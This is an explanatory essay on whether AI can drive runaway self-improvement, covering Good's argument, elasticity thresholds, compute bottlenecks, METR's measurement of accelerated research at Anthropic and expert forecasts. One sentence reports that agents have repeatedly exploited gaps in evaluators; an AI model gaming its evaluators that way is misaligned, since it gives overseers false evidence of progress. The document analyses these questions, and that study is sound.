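The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for runaway improvement in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Good's argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as its designer, and the first redesign takes 12 months. If every redesign takes three times as much work as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows. If every redesign takes only one and a half times as much work, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. On paper, this leads to an explosion within four years, because the times add up to no more than 48 months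 however many redesigns there are.

### EURISKO in the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues debated Good's argument in blog posts in late 2008. EURISKO was one of their few real examples, because it could edit its own heuristics but still ran out of useful improvements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. On this view, a few deep ideas about how to build a mind could be enough, and a single project that found them might improve its program very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson sided with Lenat, who had concluded that EURISKO needed far more knowledge. According to MinibearRex's summary of his 1 December 2008 post, in *seq rerun i heart cyc*, Hanson found it plausible that AI researchers overrate architecture and must at some point supply content. If capability comes from a huge stock of content,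 no single project can gather it quickly, and progress should be gradual and widely shared. A reader of the summary suggested a third explanation, that computers were not yet powerful enough.

Language models have since given each of them some support. A model needs an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple program extracts it from text, using far more computation than Lenat ever had.

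### What would stop the loop?

If better heuristics drive most discovery, an AI company could make rapid progress on the chips it already owns, and outsiders might see no new data centres before a large jump in ability. Progress would continue until good ideas ran out, which would happen sooner in some areas than in others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that chip code running at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve only twofold. The proven lower bound on the operations needed to multiply matrices is a similar limit.

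A program that improves only some parts of AI development would also stall. If AI can optimise only half of what makes up the cost of training, even a perfect optimiser can only halve that cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration in such cases a "growth spurt".

If discovery depends mainly on computation, its pace depends on chips, power and money. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 11-fold growth a year. With a fixed stock of chips, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and that gain would shrink if new algorithms need ever larger computers to show their advantage.

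AI could still speed up its own progress in this case, but only by a slower route. Better models would have to earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If automated discovery depends mostly on how problems are set up, the supply of good problems and trustworthy evaluators limits recursive self-improvement. Cindy Wu raised this objection to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects rapid self-improvement. She argued that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them.

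In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that AI research already has good measures, such as a model's loss on unseen text. Others could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on pre-1700 text can work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods that improve one such measure usually help elsewhere, as the Transformer did after researchers invented it for translation.

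This reply is strong for the first stage of training, where developers want to lower the loss itself. It is weaker for abilities such as research judgement, which no loss measures directly. Agents have also repeatedly exploited gaps in evaluators.

More money can increase the supply of problems. Sunehag notes that Scale AI, which prepares training material, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. These environments are realistic tasks with automatic evaluators, and experts in many fields help write them.

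Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Patel infers that AI systems could take over this work, since it requires skill in machine learning rather than in every subject the text covers. But Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may give only a one-time gain.

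### When does improvement sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues turn Good's argument into a measurable condition. The condition uses elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

Here the input is the current level of algorithmic efficiency, and the output is how much efficiency researchers add in a year. The outside supply of people and chips stays fixed. Acceleration sustains itself if the total elasticity exceeds one. To see why, suppose efficiency is 100 and is growing by 100 a year, a growth rate of 100%. The table shows what happens once efficiency doubles to 200.

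| Total elasticity | Efficiency added per year | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71% | growth slows |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | growth stays steady |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141% | growth speeds up |

Even in the top row, researchers add more each year than before, but each year's gain is a smaller fraction of the level they have reached.

The total elasticity has two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on later ones, which is below one in industries from farming to semiconductors because the easy ideas are found first. The other is a feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises research progress by 0.3%, the loop contributes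 0.6. If the direct effect is 0.2, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. Raising the 0.3 to 0.5 would bring the total to 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

An elasticity above one today may not stay above one. It falls if AI agents speed up most of the research but cannot replace people in the rest, or if experiments, data or training runs become the bottleneck.

### The 15% threshold

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities:

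return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Assuming both have been tripling every year, the return is 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the computation used for training raises that score by about seven points, which gives a value of 6.5 for the last quantity. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

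Since coding agents appeared, AI has raised programmers' productivity by an estimated 9% for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

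The engineers' figure is probably too high, and it concerns their own tasks rather than research as a whole, so the true value may be below 9%. But it is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table gives the threshold for each listed estimate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

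| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the threshold could also be higher than calculated, because research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year, which would mean that each unit of effort has achieved less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore gives little confidence about which side of the threshold AI research is on.

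### Can better thinking replace experiments?

An AI company that could run millions of automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for their experiments. More thinking might make up for this, because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. If it doesn't, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computation available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial, both starting at 1. With equal weights on the two, research output is

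output = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

and s is the elasticity of substitution. Now keep the computation fixed and multiply the labour by ten. If s is 2, r is ½ and output rises to (½ + ½ × √10)², or about 4.3. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (½ + 1/20), or about 1.8. At s = 0 the scarcer input sets the output, so extra labour adds nothing.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
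|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This number is the closest measure AI research has of how well guidance can substitute for speed, meaning how far choosing better experiments can replace running more of them. If it is low, even perfect researchers soon need more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computation and labor substitute for each other, using the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computation per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

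Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and computation strong substitutes. Their other model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments, so each experiment becomes more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

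The choice of model matters enormously for an explosion. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic quality changes the yearly progress from a given effort by φ%, and a 1% rise in effort changes it by λ%. Once AI can do all the research labour on a fixed stock of chips, explosive growth requires:

- φ + λ > 1 if the elasticity of substitution is above 1
- φ + λ/2 > 1 if it is exactly 1, with equal weights
- φ > 1 if it is below 1

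If φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8, for example, the sums are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so only strong substitutes would allow an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause one.

Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both rest on only 27 yearly records from four companies, with some wages taken from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but both results could be badly distorted if the ratio changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs.

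Two findings are reasons to take the pessimistic model seriously. If the basic model were right, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have made no difference, yet it changed the answer completely. And the largest known gains from algorithms appear only at large scale, so small experiments may not reveal them. But all the data come from before AI did much of the research, and AI researchers may be better than people at getting information out of small experiments.

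### More tasks and more workers

Models of this kind usually treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation).

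Recursive self-improvement requires progress in both AI efficiency and AI capability, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to divide the same chips among them.

Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each, which must exceed one for self-sustaining acceleration:

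| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency figure means that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling. The capability estimate is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that this length doubles about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

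Although 49% of simulations led to an explosion, Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability, since the inputs come from scattered and noisy data. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model covers only the computation that runs the AI researchers, not the computation for their experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. If experiments are a bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than these results suggest.

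### Less work or less time?

Sunehag proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, based on work instead of speed. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. This must continue over several generations. Reaching an old target more easily is not enough, because the next improvement may still be harder than the last. The ignition test on AIDE² compared improvers in this way, but its results were inconclusive.

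Progress can speed up on the calendar without passing this test, because work can move from people to machines. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours available each month, and people and chips can work at the same time. Three comparable improvements might then go as follows:

| Improvement | Researcher-hours | Chip-hours | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60,000 | 2 million | 6 months |
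| Second | 20,000 | 4 million | 4 months |
| Third | 10,000 | 8 million | 8 months |

The second improvement takes twice as much machine work but arrives sooner, because people were the bottleneck. By the third, the chips are the bottleneck and the gain has disappeared. The laboratory could still finish the third in two months with four times as many chips, but the acceleration would then come from outside inputs.

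Outside help can have the same effect. Sunehag cites GitHub, a code-sharing site, which recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of this code becomes training data, so AI companies benefit from the growing work of other people and their agents. This alone could speed up a laboratory's progress, even if each advance took more total work than the one before.

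### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best measurement of current acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. If the effects of the causes are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

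This is much more direct evidence than a survey of engineers, but the range of estimates is wide. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

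*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's other main finding, that it saw no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Self-sustaining acceleration means speeding up without any growth in chips or staff, and Anthropic's have been growing throughout. A doubled pace shows that the feedback loop through AI is now strong enough to matter, but not whether total elasticity is above one. A loop with an elasticity of 0.8 could also give a large temporary boost while its inputs keep growing.

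### Two forecasts from November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Until recently, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

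One reason is evidence from inside the companies. Besides METR's findings, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer. This increase also shows that AI researchers themselves use a growing amount of computation.

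Patel's other reason is the success of AI in mathematics. AI systems have solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. Mathematicians can see that as a serious gap, since they want understanding as well as proofs. But AI companies mainly want methods that make models measurably better, so persistence and a talent for combining known ideas may be enough. Patel's example is the Transformer, which the researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

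The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can supply the heuristics. It is weaker evidence about speed, because checking a proof takes little computation, while testing a new training method may require a large experiment.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can take recursive self-improvement very far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The disagreement is about whether AI systems with fixed chips and roughly fixed outside data could keep improving through many factors of ten before the gains run out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this.

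The historical estimates that Tadepalli collected leave room for doubt about an explosion. Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that the return to software research in computer chess was 0.83, below the value of one needed for an explosion. But other researchers' estimates for language models and computer vision are mostly above one, and language models are the more relevant case.

In the April 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they expected full automation in about 2045 or later. The episode compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. This argument concerns the whole economy, though, and AI research might speed up long before the rest of the world adapts.

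Other forecasters are closer to Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the discussion, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even Erdil's 20% is high for an event of this size, and both sides of the discussion agreed that it calls for a serious plan.
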